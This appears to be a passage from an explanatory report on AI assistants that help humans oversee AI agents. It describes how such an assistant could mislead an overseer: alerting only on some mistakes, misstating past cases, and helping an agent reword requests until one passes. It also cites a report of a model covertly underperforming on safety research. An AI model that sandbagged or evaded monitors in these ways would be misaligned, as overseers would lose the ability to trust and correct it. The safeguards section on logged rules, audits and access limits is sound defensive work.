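An assistant that is itself an advanced AI model could mislead the overseer as well as make mistakes, either because of a flaw in its training or because an attacker has tampered with it. This is plausible. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that a leading OpenAI model covertly did worse on safety research.

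Selective alerting, where the assistant flags only some kinds of mistake, is the hardest failure to notice. Suppose an overseer handles 1,000 requests from an agent and makes 20 mistakes, wrongly blocking ten actions and wrongly approving ten. If the assistant flagged only the wrong blocks, she would reverse them, which lets ten more actions through, and trust the assistant more, while the wrong approvals stood. Checking the alerts would not reveal the problem, because all ten are accurate.

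The assistant could also misrepresent the record by attaching the wrong decision to an old case or citing only the old cases that support one answer. Because of choice blindness, the overseer would probably not object. AI reviewers may be no safer, since false records swayed DeepSeek even though it had the written policy.

Finally, the assistant could help the overseen system learn which requests get approved. A policy model predicts what an overseer will approve, and an agent could use those predictions to get a bad action past her. If each rewording of a request has a 10 percent chance of passing the model's check, an agent that can test 20 rewordings has an 88 percent chance of finding one that passes. An agent could do this without ill intent, because agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes. Attackers might go further by tiring reviewers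 out or showing them harmless-looking summaries, both of which Google DeepMind anticipates in work described by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

RLHF creates a version of this problem even when no agent is looking for loopholes. Developers usually train a model to predict annotators' preferences, then train the AI system to produce answers that this model rates highly. If the same model also raised the alerts, the system would learn to avoid triggering them.

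### Safeguards

The assistant should be independent of the system it helps to oversee. At a minimum, the developer should use a different model for each, since two copies of one model would share the same flaws, and should prevent the two from exchanging messages. For simple decisions, a small regression is safer than a language model because anyone can inspect its weights. But a regression can't interpret code or long transcripts, so for harder tasks the developer must choose between a transparent model and a capable one.

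Selective alerting is harder if the developer sets the alert rule in advance. The rule should state the threshold and how the software picks past cases. The software should log its prediction before the overseer decides, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. It should keep every prediction, whether or not an alert follows. A second program can then apply the rule to the whole log and list every alert that should have appeared. It can also check the past cases shown in each alert against the original files, which the assistant should have no permission to change.

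A logged rule does not help if the predictions are skewed to stay just below the threshold. To detect that, someone has to audit a random sample of the decisions that raised no alert. If an assistant hid ten slips among 970 such decisions, a check of 100 would have about a two in three chance of catching at least one, and a check of 300 would have a 98 percent chance. Honest models miss slips too, so finding one missed slip proves little. Auditors should look for a pattern, such as missed slips that nearly all favor the agent. They also need to judge the cases without the assistant and have enough time to do it well, or fatigue will make the audit as unreliable as the approvals.

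The developer should restrict access to the policy model and its training data so that the overseen system cannot query the model, read the alerts or train on either. The system will still learn something from the overseer's approvals and refusals, which access rules cannot prevent. The software can limit this by treating reworded requests as repeats and sending them to a second person after a few attempts.
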